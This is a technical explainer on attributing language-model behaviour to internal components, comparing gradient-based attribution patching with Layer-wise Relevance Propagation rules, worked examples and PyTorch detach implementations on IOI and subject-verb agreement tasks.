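# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in place of gradients for attributing language model behaviour to components

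## What attribution methods estimate and why gradients can mislead

An attribution method estimates how much each internal part of a neural network contributed to an output. In a language model, a part can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single neuron, and the output is usually the model's preference for one next word over another. The direct way is to change each part and observe the output, which requires a separate run of the model for each one. Using gradients takes less computation. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a part changes by a tiny amount, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the parts.

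Replacing a component's value is often a large change, and in deep networks the gradient can predict the effects of large changes poorly. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is an older family of hand-designed backward rules that divide an output score among the components that produced it. An LRP pass takes about as much compute as a gradient pass, and since 2025 interpretability researchers have been using LRP coefficients in place of gradients. Gradients can fail in several ways, and whether LRP helps depends a good deal on which failure is involved.

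### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a number, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary at every position. A softmax turns the logits at each position into probabilities for the next token.

Each token enters as a vector. A running total called the residual stream carries that vector up through the layers, and every layer adds two things to it, an attention output and the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP:

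$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + \text{attn}^{(l)} + \text{mlp}^{(l)}$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes scores by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at the current and earlier positions. A softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{qk}$ that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of value vectors, $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$. The head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input.

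The MLP processes each position separately. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use an ungated MLP, which computes $W_{\text{down}}\,\phi(W_{\text{up}}x)$, where $\phi$ is an activation function such as GELU. A neuron is one coordinate of $\phi(W_{\text{up}}x)$. Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 use a gated MLP, which multiplies two branches elementwise and computes $W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$. GELU and SiLU, the usual choices for $\phi$, both multiply their input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

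A normalisation step rescales the residual stream vector before each attention or MLP layer reads it, and again before the logits are computed. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square. Much of the rest of the network is addition and matrix multiplication. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calls transformers "shockingly linear objects". This linearity is a large part of why linear approximations to them might work.

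A component is any part of the model that receives a score, such as a residual stream position, an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or a learned feature. To learn features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are the features, and people tend to find them easier to interpret than neurons.

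### Two test tasks

Nearly all the evidence about these methods comes from two small grammar tasks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) set up one of them, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A model can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

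Attributing that behaviour requires a number that measures it, called the metric. For IOI, the metric is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 for GPT-2 Small. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends logit differences over probabilities because most effects add up in logit space, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Taking the difference also cancels out anything in the model that only makes names in general more likely to come next, because that raises both logits.

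One also needs two contrasting prompts. The original input is the prompt on which we want to explain the model's behaviour, and the patch input is an altered version that supplies replacement activations. Nanda's example pairs "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence in which Mary gives the bag, so the correct answer changes from Mary to John. The comparison doesn't measure anything the two prompts share, so it can show how the model chooses between the names, but not how it recognises that the text is English or that a name should come next.

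The other task is subject-verb agreement, in which the model is given the start of a sentence and must choose the verb form that matches the subject in number. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adapted earlier data into four sentence structures, which later papers have mostly reused.

| Structure | Original input | Verb | Patch input | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
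| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The last two rows are the interesting ones because another noun stands between the subject and its verb and may differ from the subject in number. The metric is again the difference between the two verbs' logits. Some papers write it as a difference of log probabilities, which is equal because the softmax denominator cancels.

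A circuit is a small subset of components, with or without the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. For IOI, the circuit Wang and colleagues arrived at has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work, and attribution methods are meant to find such circuits with much less.

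### Activation patching

The reference measurement is activation patching, which also goes by the names causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. One runs the model on the patch input and stores its activations. Then one runs it on the original input, but overwrites a single component $n$ with its stored value, lets the rest of the run proceed as usual, and records how far the metric moved:

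$$c(n) = m\big(x_{\text{orig}} \,\big|\, n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{orig}})$$

Suppose the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". If overwriting one head lowers the metric from 3 to 1, the head scores −2, which means its normal activation was supporting the right answer. In practice, researchers average this score over many prompt pairs.

Each component requires its own run of the model. This is feasible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small but infeasible for the neurons of a large model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes, each a single neuron at one token position, in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

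Activation patching is also a less reliable standard than its role suggests. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found many variants in the literature and little consensus between them. One difference is the direction of patching. Overwriting the original run with patch activations, as in the formula above, finds components that the behaviour needs, while Nanda's own write-up patches in the other direction and finds components that suffice to restore it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, overwriting one of them changes nothing because the other still works, so both heads score zero. Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because "backup" heads took over. Grading an approximation by its agreement with activation patching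 therefore rewards it for missing the same components.

### The gradient shortcut

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces the billions of runs with a linear estimate. Hold the original input fixed and treat the metric as a function $f$ of one component's activation, with everything before that component left alone and everything after it recomputed. Activation patching measures $f(n_{\text{patch}}) - f(n_{\text{orig}})$. A Taylor expansion around the original activation gives

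$$f(n_{\text{patch}}) = f(n_{\text{orig}}) + (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{orig}})^\top \nabla f(n_{\text{orig}}) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Drop the higher-order terms, move $f(n_{\text{orig}})$ to the left, and what remains is the estimate:

$$\hat c(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}})\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{x_{\text{orig}}}$$

The activation differences come from two forward passes, one per prompt. One backward pass on the original prompt gives the gradients for every component, so three passes are enough to score them all. Nanda roughly estimated that, for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this takes 30,000 times less computation than patching each head at each position. Because the estimate is linear, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores over positions. In *Attribution Patching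 Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) applied the same estimate to the connections between components and, averaged over their tasks, recovered known circuits better than existing automated methods did.

Kramár and colleagues use the method as a filter, ranking components by their estimates and then running activation patching on the top of the list. Its proponents don't claim that it replaces activation patching. Underestimating a component is worse than overestimating it, because an overestimate wastes one run of the model, while a component ranked too low is never patched.

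### Where the estimate breaks

The accuracy of attribution patching depends on the higher-order terms it ignores being small. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) measured how well it tracks activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. On this task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching is nearly perfect for attention outputs, with a correlation of 0.979, but weaker for the residual stream (0.753) and close to useless for MLP outputs (0.195).

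The normalisation step explains the residual stream result. In a two-dimensional example, normalisation scales vectors to length one, and the metric is the first coordinate minus the second. The original activation (3, 0) normalises to (1, 0), so the metric is 1. The patch activation (0, 3) normalises to (0, 1), so the metric is −1, and the true effect of patching is −2. At (3, 0), lengthening or shortening the vector doesn't change its normalised version, so the gradient along the first axis is zero and only the change along the second axis contributes to the linear estimate. That estimate is −1, which includes the effect of adding the new information but not the effect of removing the old.

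For a single head the error is small, because in a space of hundreds of dimensions one head's output is usually almost perpendicular to the whole stream. When the patch replaces the entire stream, much of the change can lie along the direction in which the gradient is zero. Nanda expected patches near the last layer to work almost perfectly, since little computation is left there, and was surprised that LayerNorm spoiled them. He suggested treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. In the toy case this gives exactly −2, though the example favours the fix because the two vectors have the same length. He thought the fix was principled as long as the model doesn't use LayerNorm to compute anything, and broken otherwise.

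Much of the MLP figure comes from the first MLP. Nanda thinks this layer acts as an extension of the token embedding in GPT-2 Small, and that later layers use its output where one would expect them to use the token itself. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so the layer's outputs are closer to a set of separate points than to a smooth surface, and the gradient at one point gives little information about another. This explanation is a conjecture, but the problem isn't limited to GPT-2. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most learned features in Pythia-70M but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

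Saturation is the textbook example of how gradients mislead. If only one key changes, the softmax weight on it is a sigmoid of its score. Suppose patching lowers the score from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of about −0.995, so the head almost stops attending to that token. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at a score of 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, and multiplying that by the distance of −12 gives an estimate of only −0.03. A decisive component can therefore appear negligible. Kramár and colleagues plotted true ranks against estimated ranks in Pythia-12B and found many such false negatives among keys and queries, often where patching changed the attention weight a lot. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and using the gradient only from there on, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

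They describe cancellation as a second source of misses. Suppose a component adds 10 to the metric directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To guard against this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer.

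Depth may also make gradients less reliable. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues partly blame noisy gradients in large networks, citing a 2017 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues on "shattered gradients", which are so erratic that they give little information about the function's behaviour a short distance away. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' own results offer some support for this explanation but don't settle it. From Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B, the correlation drops from 0.933 to 0.395 for attention outputs and from 0.684 to 0.230 for the residual stream. In the GPT-2 family, there is no consistent trend with size: the correlation for MLP outputs rises from 0.195 in the small model to 0.551 in the medium one, then falls to 0.006 in the large one. The 2017 paper also discussed how residual connections, which transformers have, ease the problem. These correlations don't separate the effect of shattering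 from the effect of more normalisation and saturation in big models.

One established remedy is integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017 and which replaces the gradient at a single point with its average along a straight line from one activation to the other:

$$\hat c_{\text{IG}}(n) = (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{orig}})^\top \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{n_{\text{orig}} + \alpha (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{orig}})} d\alpha$$

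In the sigmoid example, the line runs from a score of 6 to −6 and crosses the steep middle of the curve. Using ten evenly spaced gradients, as Marks and colleagues do, gives an estimate of −0.994, compared with the true value of −0.995. This requires computing ten gradients instead of one.

### Scoring a whole circuit

One way to evaluate an attribution method is to compare its score for each component with the result of activation patching. The other is to take the top-scoring components as a circuit and test whether that circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Researchers usually switch a component off by mean ablation, which sets it to its average activation over a dataset. This removes what varies between prompts and keeps what is constant. Setting the activation to zero is more arbitrary, because later layers may rely on the average as a constant offset.

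Write $m(M)$ for the average metric of the full model, $m(\emptyset)$ for its value with everything ablated, and $m(C)$ for its value with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated. Then, in the version that Marks and colleagues use,

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

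Faithfulness is the share of the metric that remains when only the circuit is kept, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, so despite the name its ideal value is 0. One of the agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the circuit alone retains about a fifth of the model's preference. Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, some heads in GPT-2 Small lower the model's preference for the correct name in IOI, and a circuit that omits them can have a faithfulness above 1.

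The second number is needed to detect redundancy. If two separate sub-circuits can each do the task alone, either one has a faithfulness of 1, and only ablating it shows that the behaviour continues without it. Wang and colleagues, who proposed both criteria, defined them differently. Their version of completeness is much stricter, requiring the circuit and the full model to behave similarly after the removal of any subset of the circuit's components. Their IOI circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, and it looked complete when they removed random subsets. But a greedy search found subsets whose removal made the circuit's and model's logit differences differ by as much as 3.09. The ratio above tests the removal of only one subset, the whole circuit, so a good completeness score in the later papers is a weaker result than the name suggests.

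### How relevance propagation reached circuits

Bach and colleagues published LRP in 2015 as a way to compute how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's decision. The method starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it. The guiding principle, conservation, is that relevance should sum to the same total at every layer.

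Ding and colleagues applied LRP to neural machine translation in 2017. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, then used it to rank the attention heads in a translation model's encoder. In each layer, LRP ranked a few heads far above the rest, and many of these had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject. Voita and colleagues checked this with a separate pruning method that switched heads off during further training. The specialised heads were the last to be removed, and on one English-Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Their backward rules for LRP ignored the nonlinear activation functions.

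Transformers need their own LRP rules because propagating relevance naively through attention and normalisation breaks conservation. Ali and colleagues proposed such rules in 2022, and Achtibat and colleagues followed in 2024 with AttnLRP, a version built around attention. Both groups mainly wanted to know which input tokens mattered. In 2025, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied LRP to the model's internal components with Relevance Patching (RelP), which keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient. Nanda, who invented attribution patching, is one of the four authors of RelP.

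Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), a group at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, say in a footnote to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they developed the method concurrently and kept the name RelP for simplicity. They applied it to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. By October 2026 others had adopted it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used it to follow agreement neurons through the training of Pythia models, on prompts like "The key to the cabinet". They treat its scores as hypotheses and test every candidate set of neurons by intervention, which is the approach Nanda recommended for the gradient version.

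## How relevance is shared out in a linear layer

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, and LRP is simplest in a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. Three rules are commonly used for such layers. The most basic gives exactly the gradient, and the other two change the scores in ways that suit some purposes better than others.

### Passing a score backward

The total relevance is the value of the metric on the original input, so a logit difference of 3 gives a total relevance of 3. Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its value. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from them. The backward pass ends at the token embeddings or at the layer being scored.

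Suppose unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$. Input $i$ contributes $a_i w_{ij}$, and its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

This is the 0-rule, which some papers call the z-rule. The activation $a_i$ appears in every term, so one can take it out of the sum:

$$R_i = a_i\,\rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

The factor $\rho_i$ is the propagation coefficient, which RelP puts where attribution patching has the gradient.

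The shares of each unit add up to one, so the rule satisfies conservation:

$$m = \sum_k R_k^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots$$

Bach, Binder and colleagues defined LRP by constraints of this kind in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They left open which rule should satisfy those constraints, which is why LRP is a family of methods.

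Suppose a unit has three inputs, A, B and C. Their activations are 2, 5 and 1, and their weights are 3, −1 and 1, so they contribute 6, −5 and 1, and the unit's value is 2. If the unit's relevance is also 2, the 0-rule gives A, B and C relevances of 6, −5 and 1. B's relevance is negative because B lowered the unit's value. If the unit had instead lowered the metric, with a relevance of −2, all three signs would flip, and B's relevance would be positive because B reduced the unit's effect.

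Adding an attention or MLP output to the residual stream is also linear, with weights of one, so the same rule divides the resulting stream's relevance between the earlier stream and the output just added. The stream's relevance after the addition already includes the MLP block's share, so adding the block's relevance to it would count that share twice.

Biases absorb some of the relevance. If the example unit also had a bias of 2, its value would be 4, and the three inputs would receive 3, −2.5 and 0.5. These add up to 1, and the bias absorbs the other half. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest checking an implementation by setting all the model's biases to zero. The relevances of the input tokens should then add up to the logit.

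### The 0-rule gives the gradient

Write $g_j = \partial m/\partial z_j$ for the gradient at unit $j$, and suppose that the relevance of each unit is its value times this gradient, $R_j = z_j g_j$. Then $R_j/z_j = g_j$, and the 0-rule becomes

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

By the chain rule, if relevance equals value times gradient at the output of a linear layer, it also does at the layer's input. The equality holds at the metric itself, because the metric's gradient with respect to itself is 1. In a network made only of linear layers, the propagation coefficient is therefore the gradient, and LRP is the same as an older method, gradient × input.

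The equality also holds in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. ReLU's ratio of output to input equals its slope, since both are 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. For this reason, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that its LRP scores, from a small ReLU network, resemble gradient × input. For GELU and SiLU, the ratio and the slope are not equal, so LRP can differ from gradient × input.

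Arras and colleagues use the equality to compute LRP with ordinary automatic differentiation. They modify the nonlinear layers so that the forward pass stays the same but the backward pass follows LRP's rules, and leave the linear layers unchanged. The computation contains no fractions, so it can't divide by zero. On Llama-3.2-1B, their code for one LRP variant ran 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly at every layer.

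Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list three rules for linear layers but use only the 0-rule in their experiments on all four model families. Under this rule, relevance passes through a linear layer in the same way as the gradient does, so any improvement RelP makes over attribution patching must come from how it handles normalisation, activation functions and, in the models that have them, gates.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) go too far for transformers when they conclude, in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, that LRP's explanations inherently capture the same information as gradient-based ones. They base this on the fact that LRP's rules can be rewritten as gradient computations under certain architectural constraints. The counterevidence is a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, who took about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun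 of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb. They attributed the difference between the logits of the verb's singular and plural forms to the input tokens. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | LRP | Gradient × input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 73.8 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
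| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

LRP and the gradient treat linear layers identically, so the gap between them comes entirely from the nonlinear parts, including attention. In GPT-2 Small, the unmodified gradient does no better than chance on the benchmark. But the benchmark scores token attributions against a grammatical annotation, so it doesn't show that LRP predicts the effect of patching a component.

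### Damping noise with epsilon and gamma

The example unit has a value of only 2, but the 0-rule distributes scores of 6, −5 and 1, whose absolute values add up to 12. Most of that total comes from A and B, whose scores largely cancel. When LRP papers claim a better signal-to-noise ratio, one can read the net value as the signal and the cancelling scores as the noise.

Cancellation gets worse as the net value shrinks. Suppose the contributions were 6, −5 and −0.9, for a value of 0.1, and later layers gave the unit a relevance of 1. The 0-rule would then return 60, −50 and −9, and these could swamp the scores from every other unit in the layer. The ε-rule, which Bach and colleagues introduced for this problem, adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

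$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Compared with the 0-rule, the ε-rule multiplies the relevance passing through unit $j$ by $|z_j|/(|z_j|+\varepsilon)$. With ε = 1, a unit with a value of 20 passes on 95% of its relevance, a unit with a value of 2 passes on 67%, and a unit with a value of 0.1 passes on 9%. The constant absorbs the rest, so the rule doesn't conserve relevance.

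The γ-rule instead gives extra weight to positive weights. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

With γ = 1, positive weights count double. The example's contributions become 12, −5 and 2, which sum to 9. Scaling them to a total of 2 gives 2.67, −1.11 and 0.44. As γ grows, B's share shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches the z⁺-rule, which uses only positive weights.

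| Rule | A | B | C | Total | Sum of absolute values ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 6 | −5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| ε = 1 | 4 | −3.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 6 |
| γ = 0.25 | 4 | −2.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 3.7 |
| γ = 1 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 0.44 | 2 | 2.1 |
| γ → ∞ | 1.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 2 | 1 |

The last column shows how the two rules differ. The ε-rule shrinks the relevance given to all of a unit's inputs by the same factor, so A and B cancel as much as before, but the unit contributes less relative to its neighbours. The γ-rule keeps the unit's total relevance and reduces the cancellation between A and B.

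Both rules are crude. The ε-rule depends only on the unit's value, so it treats a unit whose large inputs cancel the same way as one whose inputs are all small. The γ-rule depends on the signs of the weights, which match the signs of the contributions only if the activations are positive. That holds after ReLU, but residual stream activations can have either sign. Suppose A's contribution of 6 came from an activation of −2 and a weight of −3, and B's −5 from an activation of −5 and a weight of 1. With γ = 1, the adjusted contributions are 6, −10 and 2, which sum to −2, and the rule returns −6, 10 and −2. These add up to 2, as conservation requires, but each has the opposite sign to the input's actual contribution.

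The αβ-rule avoids this by grouping contributions by their own sign and sharing relevance separately within each group. Its simplest setting (α = 1, β = 0) ignores negative contributions and gives 1.71, 0 and 0.29 whatever the signs of the activations. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 tutorial, reports that this setting was more stable on the deep image network GoogleNet, while α = 2, β = 1 worked well on the shallower CaffeNet.

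Damping also makes a linear layer's predicted response to a patch less accurate, which matters more for patching than for heatmaps. Suppose the patch input lowers B's activation from 5 to 1. The unit's value rises from 2 to 6, so the true effect is +4. The 0-rule's coefficient for B is −1, which predicts exactly +4. Setting ε = 1 changes the coefficient to −0.67 and the prediction to +2.67, while setting γ = 1 changes them to −0.22 and +0.89. Because the 0-rule is already exact in a linear layer, damping can improve the estimate only by offsetting errors that arise elsewhere in the network.

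Image researchers often have other goals, such as making the relevance map smooth for the people who will look at it. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) recommends the γ-rule for layers near the input for this reason. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in the middle and a special rule for pixels.

The size of ε varies widely. The package documented in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* defaults to 0.000001, which would barely change the worked example. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses 0.1, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1. The effect of each value depends on the typical size of $z_j$. A relatively small ε only prevents division by zero,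 while a relatively large one can change which units matter.

For language models, the case for either rule rests more on convention than on direct comparison. Arras and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say that ε has worked well on text and that γ and αβ suit convolutional image models better, but their own benchmark doesn't vary ε or γ. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts ε for numerical stability, because denominators can approach zero in deep networks, but this doesn't show that ε makes the scores more accurate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran only the 0-rule, so their results don't show whether ε or γ would improve RelP.

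### The Taylor expansion behind the rules

So far the rules are recipes. Deep Taylor Decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2017, derives many of them from Taylor expansions.

Bach and colleagues had already considered expanding the whole network around a root, an input at which the output is zero. The difference between the actual input and the root then shows what the output depends on. But a root close to an image can look identical to it, which makes the difference uninformative, and a root further away tends not to be a realistic image. Deep Taylor Decomposition looks for a root for one unit at a time, which is much easier.

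Assume that the relevance of unit $j$ is its value times a constant, $R_j = c_j z_j$. Choose a root $\tilde a$, a set of input activations at which $z_j = 0$. Expanding around it gives each input the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = c_j\, w_{ij}\,(a_i - \tilde a_i)$$

For a linear unit the expansion is exact, and the shares add up to $R_j$. Repeating the step in the layer below requires the relevance of each input to also be its activation times a roughly constant factor. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) argues that this holds approximately in ReLU networks. The approximation is the weak point, because the factor treated as constant depends on activations that would also change if the input moved to the root.

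Different roots give different rules. In the worked example, where $c_j = 1$, the root (0, 0, 0) gives the 0-rule. For the γ-rule, the search for a root starts at the actual activations (2, 5, 1) and moves towards zero, with inputs that have positive weights moving faster. With γ = 1 it reaches a root at about (1.11, 3.89, 0.56), much closer to the actual activations than the origin is. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) describes the γ- and z⁺-rules as different directions in which to search for a root.

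The ε-rule corresponds to stopping before the unit's value reaches zero. With ε = 1, the expansion point is a third of the actual activations, where the unit's value is still 0.67, and the rule loses that much relevance.

### Why conservation isn't enough

The freedom to choose a root is also a problem. For any three scores $R_i$ that add up to 2, setting $\tilde a_i = a_i - R_i/(c_j w_{ij})$ gives a root that produces exactly those scores, provided no weight is zero. A Taylor expansion can therefore justify every conserving split of the example, so we need some further reason to prefer a particular root.

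Bach and colleagues gave an early counterexample. Sharing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives 1 to A, 0.83 to B and 0.17 to C. The total is right, but B appears to support a unit that it opposes.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that conserving rules can credit an input that has no effect on the output. For example, in a network with inputs $D = 1$ and $E = 2$, one unit computes $E + D = 3$, another computes $E - D = 1$, and the output adds them to get 4. D cancels out, so changing it has no effect, and the 0-rule correctly gives it zero relevance. The γ-rule with γ = 1 gives D 1 from the unit where it is added and −0.33 from the unit where it is subtracted, for a total of 0.67. E receives 3.33, so the total relevance is still 4, as conservation requires.

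When a network multiplies its inputs together, relevance scores that conserve the output may not match the effect of removing each input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers the product of 2, 3 and 4, using a rule that splits relevance equally at every multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both splits add up to the output of 24, but they give the largest share to different inputs, even though the two networks compute the same function. Setting any one input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so each input's removal score is 24. These scores add up to 72, so no method that conserves relevance could match them.

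Conservation also matters less for RelP than for heatmaps, because it concerns activations times coefficients, while RelP multiplies the coefficients by the difference between two activations. In a purely linear network with the 0-rule, RelP's scores for a whole layer add up to the change in the metric from patching that layer. With the γ-rule, or in a network with nonlinear parts, conservation doesn't guarantee this.

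## Choosing rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates

The 0-rule and the gradient agree on linear layers, so an LRP pass differs from backpropagation only at the nonlinear steps. In a transformer, these are normalisation, the activation function, the product inside a gated MLP, and attention. Researchers who use RelP disagree about attention but use the same rules for the other three. Each rule holds constant something that the gradient lets vary, which makes the effects of some patches easier to predict and others harder.

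### Holding a factor constant

Normalisation and activation functions both multiply their input by a factor that depends on that same input. RMSNorm multiplies a vector by one over its root mean square, and SiLU multiplies a number by its sigmoid. For a single number $x$,

$$f(x) = c(x)\,x, \qquad f'(x) = c(x) + x\,c'(x)$$

The first term of the gradient treats the factor as a fixed weight, and the second accounts for how the factor changes with $x$. LRP keeps only the first term. This leaves a linear layer with weight $c(x)$, to which the 0-rule applies.

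Suppose a patch changes the input from $x$ to $x'$. The true output is $c(x')\,x'$ and the rule predicts $c(x)\,x'$, so the prediction is off by

$$\big[c(x) - c(x')\big]\,x'$$

This error is zero if the factor has the same value before and after the patch, or if the patch sets the input to zero, so the rule can be exact even for large patches. For small patches the gradient is normally more accurate, because it is correct to first order and the rule omits a first-order term.

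The case $x' = 0$ restates conservation. The input's relevance, $x\,c(x)$, equals the output, so the rule predicts that setting the input to zero removes the whole output. This is correct for any function with $f(0) = 0$, including RMSNorm, GELU and SiLU. But the patch input in RelP is another prompt, whose activations are seldom zero. Arora and colleagues use a zero baseline when they have no patch input, and that setting suits these rules better.

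Holding a factor constant takes very little code. Libraries for automatic differentiation have a function that returns a number unchanged but blocks the gradient from flowing through it. In PyTorch this function is `detach`. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, recommended putting it at the right places in the model's code and then computing gradient × input as usual. In outline, the three changes are:

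```python
# RMSNorm: hold the divisor constant
rms = torch.sqrt(x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps)
y = gain * x / rms.detach()

# SiLU: hold the sigmoid constant
y = z * torch.sigmoid(z).detach()

# Gated MLP: halve the gradient through the product
p = gate * value
y = 0.5 * p + 0.5 * p.detach()
```

Every line returns the same number as the original code, so the model's logits shouldn't change, and comparing them with the original logits is an easy first test for mistakes. Arora and colleagues call the modified network, which has the original forward pass but a different backward pass, a replacement model. The divisor and the sigmoid are constant only in the backward pass, since the model recomputes them for every prompt. Ali and colleagues note that the backward pass takes no longer than the ordinary one, and usually less time, because it computes fewer derivatives. Arras and colleagues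 later proved, rule by rule, that detaching these factors gives the same relevance as applying the LRP formulas explicitly.

### Normalisation

Ali and colleagues worked out what happens to gradient × input in LayerNorm. If $y$ is the normalised version of $x$, before any learned gain and bias, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

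Here $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, the bracket is about 0.00001, so only a hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse".

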